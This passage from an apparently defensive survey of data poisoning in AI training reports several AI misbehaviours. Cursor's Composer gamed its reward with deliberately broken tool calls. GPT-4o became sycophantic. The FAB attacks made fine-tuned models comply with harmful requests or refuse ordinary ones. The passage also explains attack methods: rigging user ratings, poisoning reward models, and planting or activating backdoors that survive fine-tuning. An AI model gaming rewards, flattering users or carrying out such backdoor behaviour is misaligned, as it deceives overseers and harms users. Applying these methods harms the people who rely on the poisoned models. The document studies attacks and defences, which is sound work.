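Before training, *r* and *z* are both zero, so the loss is 0.5. If an update doubles the probability of an upvoted answer while *z* stays near zero, *r* becomes 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.483. For a downvoted answer, the same change raises the loss to 0.517. Training therefore makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true or who rated it.

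### Getting the model to give the false answer

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to claim that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in the African jungle. If the attacker asks about the wag directly, the chatbot says it knows of no such animal, so the attacker has no false answer to upvote.

Hilel and colleagues get around this by asking the model to choose at random between two sentences, one in which wags exist and one in which they don't. The attacker upvotes the first and downvotes the second. The user dictates the words, as with Tay's "repeat after me" command, but here the rating definitely goes into training.

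The method works only if the model gives the false answer some of the time. If it never does, the attacker has no false answer to upvote, and if it always does, upvotes can't raise the answer's probability, which is already 100%.

The attack is weaker when the model almost always or almost never picks the false sentence. Let *p* be the chance that the model picks it, so the attacker can upvote it in a share *p* of conversations. At the start of training, each upvote moves the model's score for that sentence by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, so the average effect per conversation is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Downvotes on the true sentence have the same average effect. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, which makes the attack about 25 times weaker.

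A random choice is therefore close to ideal. GPT-5 gave the false sentence 43% of the time, and two open 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time. Even at 68%, the effect is 87% of the maximum.

The attacker still needs the model to carry this preference over to ordinary questions that don't offer a choice of sentences. To help with this, Hilel and colleagues also tested a version that ends the prompt with the target question, "What is a wag?"

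### What 200 ratings did

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B and 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. In the test, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about the invented animal.

| What the attacker could do | How often the model chose the false statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 5% |
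| Rate the randomly chosen sentences | 51% |
| Rate them, with the target question added to the prompt | 65% |
| Write the training examples directly | 97% |

Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed. When the attacker wrote the examples, for instance, the score fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

The test about the animal had only two options, so random guessing would pick the false statement half the time. The 51% result shows that the ratings removed the model's preference for the right answer, but not that they made it prefer the wrong one. At 65%, the model favoured the false statement, though not strongly.

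The rate was higher for false financial news. After training on ratings that favoured invented headlines, such as one reporting a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index, the model chose the false statement 80.7% of the time. It already did so 34% of the time without poisoning, so the increase was smaller than in the invented-animal test.

Hilel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback in the news test. The effect became statistically significant at 100 poisoned examples. The success rate was still 73% after they diluted the poisoned feedback with 10,000 ordinary examples, a ratio the paper gives as 1 to 100. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed in supervised fine-tuning stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, and Hilel and colleagues suggest a similar reason.

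In a third test, the attacker upvoted code that doesn't check whether a website's security certificate is genuine, which leaves the program's connection open to interception. Given a secure and an insecure version, the model then preferred the insecure one 53% of the time.

### Choosing a false claim or volunteering it

Most chatbot users ask open questions, so Hilel and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the model's free-form answers. In these answers, the attack on factual claims mostly failed. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model returned to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false claim. Their conference poster reports rates of 11% for invented animals and 8% for financial news, even with large amounts of training data.

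The attacker who could write training examples directly got the false claim into 93% of free-form answers about the animal. So the training method can teach a model new "facts", but an ordinary user's ratings are a poor way to do it. The paper's claim that one user can inject knowledge into a model is much better supported for multiple-choice tests than for normal conversation.

The insecure code is more worrying, because it appeared in 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks after only 200 poisoned examples. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to strengthen a behavior a model already has than to make it contradict facts it has learned. A real attacker might therefore do better by reinforcing an existing bad behavior than by trying to insert a false fact.

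These experiments simulated the whole feedback system. The researchers assembled the poisoned examples largely from sentences prepared in advance, after checking separately that models would produce such sentences on request. They also used a small model, and commercial services may have safeguards they couldn't test.

Real feedback is messier than the public dataset that represented it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied comments such as "Great job!" in two large collections of real conversations. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. They also found that simply training a model to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones can make it worse. An operator therefore can't count on honest feedback to correct a poisoned model.

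### Training on pairs of answers

Another common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × (r_chosen − r_rejected))

Here *r* has the same meaning as in KTO. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

The version of *LLM Hypnosis* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds a test with DPO. With 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, the false claim about the animal appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. KTO had reached 65% on the multiple-choice test. The abstract says that the effects persist under both methods, and the paper calls them comparable, but these results don't support that.

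*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar weakness even though its poisoned pairs contained the attacker's chosen answers. The attacker wanted models to express negative views about AI whenever the subject came up. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model, although both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs.

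This is probably because DPO rewards a relative change. If the chosen answer's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand while the rejected answer's stays the same, the model favours the chosen answer 100 times more than before but will still almost never write it. DPO is therefore harder to attack in these two setups, but this is only weak evidence that it would resist other attacks.

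### When the reward model learns the poison

A poisoned reward model can have a much larger effect, because the language model keeps training on whatever the reward model scores highly. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker more control than Hilel and colleagues did. The attacker adds complete preference pairs to a public dataset, and the preferred answers mention a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, positively or negatively. Poisoned pairs made up 1% of one of the two datasets and 4.6% of the other.

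The researchers used the poisoned data to train both a language model and a reward model. For each prompt, the language model wrote 32 answers and the reward model picked the best one. The researchers then trained the language model on those best answers, and repeated this process three times.

An attack counted as successful if the share of top-ranked answers that mentioned the name in the intended tone kept rising and ended at 10% or more. By this measure, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. For positive mentions, 10 of the 12 attacks raised the share to at least 95%. Negative mentions were much harder to produce, and in five cases the final share was 3% or less. The poison barely changed the reward models' accuracy on clean preference pairs.

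A rare answer becomes common through repeated selection. If 5% of the language model's answers mention Coca-Cola, about 81% of prompts will produce at least one such answer in a group of 32, and a poisoned reward model will tend to choose that answer. If only 1% mention it, about 28% of prompts will. In the experiments, every attack succeeded when the initial language model used the name in the intended tone more than 5.3% of the time. As with the random-choice attack, feedback can reinforce an answer only if the model already produces it sometimes.

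As a defence, Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend training the reward model on trusted data, or at least on data from a different source than the language model's. When they used a clean reward model to rank the poisoned language model's answers, it selected few that mentioned the name until most of the answers did. Searching for the poison directly would be difficult because the poisoned answers closely resembled the originals.

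A human tester would easily notice the strongest attacks, though, such as one that makes a chatbot praise Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, even where it is irrelevant. The researchers left it to future work to limit the mentions to suitable prompts.

### How ChatGPT became too agreeable

Ratings can damage a widely used model even without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

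OpenAI's early assessment was that the user-rating signal and other changes, including ones to memory and newer data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI didn't show that the ratings would have caused it alone. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

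Offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, then restored the previous version over about 24 hours.

A narrower change, such as a backdoor, would have been even harder to catch. The trial also relied partly on user feedback, which may not reveal a fault that user feedback helped to create. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, take testers' impressions more seriously and let behavioural problems block a launch.

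### Ratings and acceptances in other products

Meta uses ratings more cautiously in its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up, but found these predictors unsuitable as direct rewards. For example, people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot says something flattering or wishes them good night, so the predictor learns to favour flattery.

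Because user ratings are noisy, Meta uses the predicted ratings only to help choose among candidate answers and bases the main reward on trained annotators' preferences. *Best-of-Venom* similarly advises getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, but to guard against poisoning.

Before training, Meta also filters conversations for safety and privacy, removes prompts that are too similar, and limits each chatbot character to 3% of the conversations. The similarity filter could remove many of the repetitive prompts in Hilel and colleagues' attack. Rewording the prompts might not help an attacker much, because the filter compares numerical representations of the text rather than exact words. The 3% limit is less useful against a small attack, since it would still allow 3,000 conversations with one character in a set of 100,000.

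The code editor Cursor trains its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit, on whether programmers accept its suggestions by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified version of the reward in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion zero. Making a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of releasing a model and collecting new data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

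Cursor does something similar with Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing for significant regressions. Even without an attacker, Composer learned to exploit the reward. It made deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor fixed both problems, but they show how quickly a mistake in the feedback system can change the model.

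Cursor's scale may protect it from a small attack. Hilel and colleagues updated their model after every 33 examples, about three of which were poisoned on average. Cursor's Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours, so 200 false acceptances would be 0.0006% of the total. If Cursor averages all those requests into one update, the poison would have very little effect. The finding that poisoning takes a near-constant number of examples, regardless of dataset size, may therefore not apply here, but nobody appears to have tested it on a system like this.

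The operator also needs a trustworthy source of acceptance signals. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training, in which the editor plugin reports whether the user accepted each suggestion. An attacker who modifies the plugin could report acceptances that never happened. The server should at least check that each report matches a suggestion it sent, though this wouldn't stop someone from falsely accepting a real suggestion.

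### Limits on each user

None of these accounts from OpenAI, Meta and Cursor describes a limit on how much one user's feedback can affect an update. The companies may have such limits but keep them private, because the details would help attackers.

Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute would make the attack on Zephyr harder but not impossible. If the limit were five ratings per update, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200. As with fine-tuning datasets, a limit set as a fixed number is safer than one set as a percentage.

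It also has to cover more than one update. With a new model every five hours, a single account that contributed five ratings to each update would reach 200 in just over eight days. Training on honest data might weaken the early poison in the meantime, as it can weaken backdoors in federated learning.

An operator could also exclude ratings on answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt. This would stop the made-up animal attack, where the attacker supplies the whole sentence. It would probably not stop the insecure code attack, because the attacker names only one setting and the model writes the rest of the program.

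## Poisoned base models that are fine-tuned later

Most organisations start from an *open-weight* language model, whose parameters anyone can download, and fine-tune it on their own data rather than training one from scratch. They don't always get the model from its original developer. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. All of them differ from the originals, so a user can't easily tell whether anything else changed too.

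Fine-tuning a poisoned checkpoint on clean data can still produce a harmful model. The checkpoint may contain a backdoor that survives the fine-tuning. Or the harmful behaviour may be dormant in the downloaded model until the fine-tuning activates it.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

The spam filter's backdoor would survive any amount of fine-tuning on messages that lack the nonsense word. But fine-tuning partly disrupts backdoors in neural networks, so attackers have looked for ones that it disrupts as little as possible. In *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Yao, Li and colleagues planted an unfinished backdoor in an image classifier, tying the trigger to the internal features of something the classifier had no label for yet, such as a particular person's face. The backdoor became active when a customer added that label. It survived fine-tuning because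 customers often freeze a network's early layers and retrain only the last ones.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig did something similar for language models in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020). They used rare words as triggers, for the same reason the spammer uses a nonsense word. They also added a penalty to the backdoor training that applied whenever it would move the parameters in the opposite direction from the victim's expected fine-tuning.

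Hubinger, Denison and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors in language models could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs that provoke the bad behaviour, could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

A backdoor may not survive later training. Souly and colleagues almost erased one with enough clean data, and many federated backdoors fade once the attacker leaves. But the backdoors in the heavily poisoned agents of *Malice in Agentland* survived training on thousands of clean examples.

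### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

The quickest way to remove a backdoor is to train the model to ignore its trigger. According to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, Briefly's summary of work by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 100 training examples that showed the model ignoring the trigger greatly weakened a backdoor planted with 250 poisoned examples, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. But this method requires knowing the trigger, and someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

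Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect way to remove an unknown backdoor. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger and action they choose, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. This may also remove the unknown backdoor if the two rely on some of the same mechanisms inside the model.

They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, acting as an agent in simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The original backdoors made the agent do things like delete files or transfer money when it encountered a trigger, such as a certain user location or language. Most of them had an attack success rate close to 100%, meaning the agent carried out the attacker's action in nearly all tasks that contained the trigger. The table shows the state of the original backdoors after the first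 half of the procedure, when the defender had planted the second backdoor but not yet removed it.

| Fate of the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased (success rate below 5%) | 56 |
| Rerouted (the agent still recognises the trigger but no longer carries out the original action) | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted (success rate of 50% or more) | 15 |
| No result, because the second backdoor didn't take hold | 15 |

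The paper's headline figure of 56% erased therefore refers to the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor took hold. In another 19, the original action was gone but the original trigger still had some effect. In 8 of those 19, that trigger set off the defender's planted action at least half the time, so a defender who stopped then could have an agent with two working triggers.

In the second half, the defender trains the agent on examples that contain the known trigger but show harmless behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared two versions:

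- **Carry on with the task.** The agent does what the user asked and doesn't mention the trigger. The original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.
- **Recognise and refuse.** The agent states that it has noticed the trigger, declines the harmful action and then does the user's task. The rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

Continuing with the task looks better, but with so few runs the difference could be chance. Both figures also overstate the effect of the second half of the procedure, because in a disproportionate number of these runs the original backdoor had not persisted after the first half. The figures show how the whole procedure tends to end, not how often the final step disables a backdoor that still works.

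It's also unclear how much clean data the clean-up needs, because the paper says it took two passes over the data but doesn't give the number of examples. Planting each original backdoor took 3,432 or 3,920 steps of two examples over four passes, which works out at about 1,700 to 2,000 examples, half of them poisoned. If the clean-up used a similar number, most companies that fine-tune agents could afford it.

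Huang and colleagues also don't report a more basic comparison, in which the defender skips the second backdoor and just fine-tunes the poisoned agent on the same amount of clean data. Without it, we can't tell how much the second backdoor helps. Any substantial fine-tuning at the same learning rate might have erased many of these backdoors.

The original backdoor never persisted when the defender's trigger was of the same general type, for example when both were locations. A defender doesn't know which type the attacker used, but could try several. When attackers planted two to four backdoors together, a new backdoor erased only 36% of the originals, though training the agent to ignore one of the originals still removed 52 of 60 others.

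Durability also depended on which language model had written the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent backdoors and replanted them using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defender's fine-tuning erased four of the five. The test was small, but it suggests that backdoors with identical success rates at release can differ greatly in how long they last. An attacker could try several poisoning methods and publish the model with the most durable backdoor.

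Huang and colleagues examined the inner layers of one successfully cleaned agent and still found signs that it recognised the original trigger, although it behaved normally. They didn't test whether later fine-tuning could reconnect the trigger to a harmful action.

Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors without training, by adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal values as it ran. In 16 backdoored models, an adjustment based on general questions worked no better than a random one. An adjustment based on the trigger worked better, but making it again requires knowing the trigger.

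### Behaviour that only fine-tuning brings out

The victim's own training completes a dormant attack. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues call their version Finetuning-activated Adversarial Behaviors (FAB) in *Watch your steps* (2025).

Suppose that fine-tuning on almost any dataset moves a model's parameters in roughly the same direction, by a distance *u* that is 0 for the published checkpoint and 1 after a typical run. The attacker arranges the parameters so that the log-odds of the model mentioning a certain brand are −6 + 8*u*. The model then mentions the brand 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% of the time afterwards, although the victim's data never mentions it.

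A real model has no single number like *u*, so the attacker has to find suitable parameters by optimisation. FAB does this by simulating the victim's fine-tuning and minimising:

total error = a × D(θ) + b × E(F(θ)) + c × E(θ + noise)

- θ is the set of parameters that the attacker will publish.
- D(θ) measures how much the published model's answers differ from those of a clean model. Keeping it low makes the checkpoint look harmless.
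- F(θ) is the model after a simulated fine-tuning run of 50 steps on a general dataset.
- E measures how far a model is from giving the attacker's chosen answers, so a low value means that the attack works.
- The last term adds random noise to the parameters, so that the attack doesn't depend too closely on the simulated run.
- a, b and c set the importance of each term.

E applies to the model after fine-tuning, while D applies to it before. To reduce E(F(θ)) exactly, the attacker would have to work out how a small change in θ carries through all 50 simulated steps, which takes a great deal of computation. As a shortcut, Gloaguen and colleagues calculate the gradient at the end of the simulated run and apply it directly to the starting parameters.

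They tested three behaviours on three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-2. The behaviours were mentioning a fast-food chain in answers to general questions, complying with harmful requests (as judged by GPT-4.1), and refusing ordinary requests with a flimsy excuse. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of test answers that showed the behaviour, first for the attacked model and then for a clean model that went through the same fine-tuning.

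| Behaviour and model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After maths | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama 1B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 11.3 / 0.0 | 27.5 / 0.0 | 48.3 / 0.0 |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 0.0 | 65.3 / 0.0 | 43.8 / 0.0 |
| Harmful compliance, Llama 1B | 14.2 / 13.9 | 51.5 / 10.6 | 82.8 / 32.6 | 93.0 / 19.8 | 73.6 / 8.8 |
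| Harmful compliance, Llama 3B | 3.1 / 4.4 | 55.5 / 11.0 | 89.9 / 42.7 | 94.7 / 24.2 | 92.1 / 22.5 |
| Refusing, Llama 1B | 1.8 / 2.8 | 2.0 / 4.0 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 25.2 / 3.1 | – |
| Refusing, Phi-2 | 4.6 / 2.6 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 8.7 / 0.5 | 21.7 / 6.3 | – |

Harmful compliance is the most alarming result. Fine-tuning weakens safety training even in the clean models, so the attack only has to strengthen an existing effect. Causing refusals is much harder because most fine-tuning data teaches a model to answer.

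But an attacker could cause more refusals than the table shows. In a later test on Phi-2, Gloaguen and colleagues tried four settings for how much weight the attack gave to looking harmless, and averaged the results from five attacked models at each. At the second-lowest weight, the models refused 5% of ordinary requests before fine-tuning on maths and 83% afterwards. This is an availability attack, and going back to the previous checkpoint wouldn't solve it. The restored model would work, but fine-tuning it again would probably produce the same result.

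### How much the victim's choices matter

Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate the advertising at all. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a direct conflict between that dataset's ordinary answers and the attacker's. However, the attacker had also used that dataset to simulate the fine-tuning, and the match itself may have weakened the attack. When the researchers repeated the attack with simulations on code, maths or medical questions, it was always weakest against a victim who used the same dataset as the simulation. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's data, and a broad dataset worked best for the simulation.

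The paper's own results contradict its description of FAB as "remarkably robust" to the victim's other choices. The next table gives the advertising rate for Llama 1B, averaged over five runs, when the victim changes one aspect of the fine-tuning.

| Victim's fine-tuning | Medical questions | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setup (all parameters, 2,000 steps) | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
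| Learning rate rises gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA adapter instead of all parameters | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Double the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| A fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Adafactor, a different method of calculating each step | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Plain gradient steps | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The attack survives a longer training run well, but most of the other changes cut it to a small fraction of its original strength. In the simple example, a lower learning rate would leave *u* at perhaps 0.3, and the brand would appear in under 3% of answers. This doesn't explain why the attack also fails at a higher learning rate, where larger steps may overwrite what the attacker prepared.

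This is only somewhat reassuring for the many people who use LoRA. All of these tests used the advertising attack on the smallest model. Harmful compliance was much stronger in the main tests, and Gloaguen and colleagues didn't try it with the same changes. An attacker could also simulate LoRA instead of ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who publishes a checkpoint for thousands of people to download needs the attack to work for only some of them.

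### How cheaply someone can poison a checkpoint

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear showed how little it costs to put an ordinary backdoor in an open-weight model. She is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the software-security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* that the job took about an hour and cost under $100. ThreatCluster, which summarises security news, reports that she used ten training examples and that the backdoor allowed remote code execution.

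Ten examples is fewer than the 17 to 20 that Souly and colleagues' formula gives for a 50% success rate, but of the same order of magnitude. The price is also similar to that of other demonstrations. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb writes that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 on a backdoor that made a 7-billion-parameter coding model steal passwords and other credentials. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada experimented on five open models with different architectures and found it simple to make a model insert malicious code into particular software projects. FAB takes more computation because of the simulated runs, but attacking Llama 1B took only three and a half hours on a single data-centre processor.

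These figures cover making the poisoned model, not how well a $100 backdoor would survive somebody else's fine-tuning. The attacker also has to persuade people to download the model, and one way is to offer something useful. Gloaguen and colleagues made a version of Llama 3B that scored 48% on a test in Galician, a language most models handle poorly, compared with 42% for the ordinary model. Their version mentioned the fast-food chain in 1.4% of answers before fine-tuning, 74% after fine-tuning on maths and 92% after fine-tuning on medical questions.

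Semgrep's essay *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It mainly argues that such poisoning could go unnoticed, because there is no reliable way to find a backdoor by inspecting a model's parameters. It calls for independent auditors and better records of how developers trained each model.

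flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that access to the parameters is what makes an audit possible in the first place, whereas the provider of a closed model can swap it without telling anyone. It also points out that a tampered copy is a different file, so users who stick to the original developer's release are unaffected. Both sides have a point. The original release is the safer choice, but it doesn't help someone who wants a variant that only a stranger offers, and access to the parameters makes an audit possible without making it reliable.

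### Testing before and after fine-tuning

A test of the downloaded checkpoint examines θ, but a dormant attack takes effect only in F(θ), the model the user later produces by fine-tuning. The attacker has also trained θ to pass such tests, since the first term in the FAB formula penalises any visible difference from a clean model. More test questions won't reveal the behaviour if θ doesn't have it yet.

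Benchmarks may reveal some damage. The FAB advertising version of Phi-2 scored 66.5% on a set of science questions, against 76.3% for the clean model. But a user would need a clean version to notice the drop, and clumsy training could also cause a drop of that size.

Testing a checkpoint works much better if its parameters are altered first. Storing each parameter of the attacked Llama 1B in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory, shifts all the parameters slightly. This raised the advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8% without any fine-tuning, although 8-bit storage had no such effect. Adding enough random noise also exposed the attack. The rate was 0.6% at the lowest noise level tested, 11.6% at twice that level and 99.1% at four times that level. The harmless behaviour seems to occupy a small region around the published parameters, and any large enough change moves the model out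 of it. Both checks take little compute, but Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test them against an attacker who had prepared for them.

Testing after fine-tuning checks the model that will be used. If that model misbehaves in 11.3% of answers, the lowest rate among the successful advertising attacks in the main tests, a test of 50 ordinary questions will miss the problem only about once in 400 tries. But the questions need to cover more than the task the user trained for. A company that fine-tunes a model on medical questions and then tests only its medical accuracy could easily miss an advertisement in an answer about public transport.

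To test for harmful compliance, the user also needs a comparison, because fine-tuning on code raised even the clean Llama 3B's rate from 4% to 43%. The user could fine-tune a base model from a trusted source on the same data. If only the downloaded model ends up with a very high rate, its checkpoint is probably the cause.

Testing after fine-tuning still can't rule out a backdoor. Gloaguen and colleagues combined the two kinds of attack in a version of Llama 1B that, once fine-tuned, advertised only when the request contained a certain keyword. Before fine-tuning, it advertised just 0.1% of the time even with the keyword, so someone who knew the keyword would have found almost nothing. After fine-tuning, it advertised 40% to 68% of the time with the keyword and at most 0.4% of the time without it, so tests using ordinary questions would still miss the attack.

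Scanners that look inside the model for signs of a backdoor, without waiting for somebody to type the trigger, may eventually help. Microsoft has published research towards one for open-weight language models. AI News reports that the scanner doesn't repair a model it flags, so the user's main option is to discard the model. Scanning the downloaded model may also be too early to catch a dormant attack, because the link between keyword and advertisement doesn't yet affect the model's answers. It would make more sense to scan the model after fine-tuning, and again after any further training.

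## Models trained on a sequence of tasks

*Continual learning* means training a model on a sequence of tasks while trying to keep what it learned earlier. For example, a shop's image classifier might learn ten new products each season, after the operator has deleted the previous season's photos to save space or protect privacy. Unlike in test-time adaptation, the new examples usually have labels.

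The main difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*. Training on a new task changes parameters that earlier tasks depend on, and if the old examples are gone, the new data doesn't correct the damage. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It reached 93% accuracy when it learned all ten together, but only 61% when it learned them two at a time, even with a method designed to reduce forgetting.

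One remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new data. Another is *regularisation*, which needs no stored examples and penalises changes to the old model:

total error = error on the new task + λ × departure from the old model

A high λ protects old knowledge but makes new tasks harder to learn.

Training on tasks in sequence also lets an attacker damage tasks whose data they never altered. A poisoned task may be the model's only training data for a while, without the clean examples of other tasks that ordinary training would mix in, so it can overwrite earlier knowledge. Every later task then starts from the damaged parameters.

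### Poisoning a single task

In Pawlak and colleagues' study, the attacker can see and change the data for only one task and can't see the model. The attacker doesn't change any labels and only applies a standard image corruption, usually blur.

The table shows accuracy on clean test images, measured at the end of training. The attacker poisoned the third of five CIFAR-10 tasks. The sequential rows use Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a regularisation method that trains the new model to give outputs similar to those of the old one.

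| Training | Blurred images | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | None | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| All classes together | One class | 46.2% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| In sequence | None | 50.2% | 62.3% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| In sequence | Both classes in the task | 39.9% | 59.1% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| In sequence | One class | 41.9% | 43.8% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

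When the model learned all the classes together, the damage stayed within the poisoned task. When it learned the tasks in sequence, blurring one of the poisoned task's two classes lowered performance by 18.5 points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. Blurring both classes did much less harm. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that when only one class is blurred, the model learns to tell the two apart by the blur instead of by the objects, which interferes with later learning.

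Changing λ shifts the damage between earlier and later tasks. On CIFAR-100, raising it from 1 to 10 reduced the loss on later tasks from 12.6 points to 7.4, but increased the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1.

The attack needs far more poisoned data than the language-model backdoors that took a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-100, the attacker had to corrupt every image in half of the task's classes, and corrupting only 80% of those images was much less effective. Corrupting that much data is still plausible if one supplier provides all the data for a task. The results are less informative for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. EWC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 18% without an attack, compared with 10% for guessing, so an attack could not reduce it by much.

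An operator who sets aside part of the new data for testing may not notice the attack, because the test images are blurred too. Pawlak and colleagues therefore propose saving a checkpoint before each task, checking how training changed the network, and restoring the checkpoint if the change looks suspicious. Their detector adds up, layer by layer, how far the network's average internal values have moved. It compares the rate of increase with a threshold from an early task that the operator trusts.

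With the threshold set at the highest value from the trusted task, the detector caught 80% of the poisoned tasks when every class was corrupted and 60% when half were. A slightly lower threshold raised these figures to 85% and 70%. In the half-corrupted test, both thresholds wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean tasks. According to the paper, 92% of the test tasks were clean, but its percentages fit a set of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks. If only 8% of tasks were poisoned, more than a quarter of the alarms in the half-corrupted test would be false, and the operator would lose a legitimate task to each one.

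A store of 2,000 clean old examples removed all the damage to other tasks, though performance on the poisoned task was still worse. Pawlak and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a store will always be clean.

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, tested methods that store old examples. In their simplest attack, the attacker labels all of a task's images as a class that the model will learn later, such as labelling handwritten 2s as 9s. This lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62% on handwritten digits and up to 40% on CIFAR-10. The attacker has to know a future label, and anyone who looked at the images would see that the labels were wrong.

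Subtler changes to one task's pixels damaged the next task much less reliably. In one version, accuracy on the next task rose in five of eight cases for iCaRL, a replay method. Kluss and Bunzel also reduced accuracy to nearly zero in some tests, but in those tests they altered the victim task's own data, which is ordinary poisoning.

### Which attacks a learner can recover from

Later clean data may repair the damage if the sequence continues for long enough. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) work out when regularisation can guarantee this. They classify attacks by how they grow with *T*, the number of tasks. The size of an attack, *M*, is the average squared change it makes to a task's data.

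| Type of attack | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Frequent | The number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to *T*, such as one task in ten |
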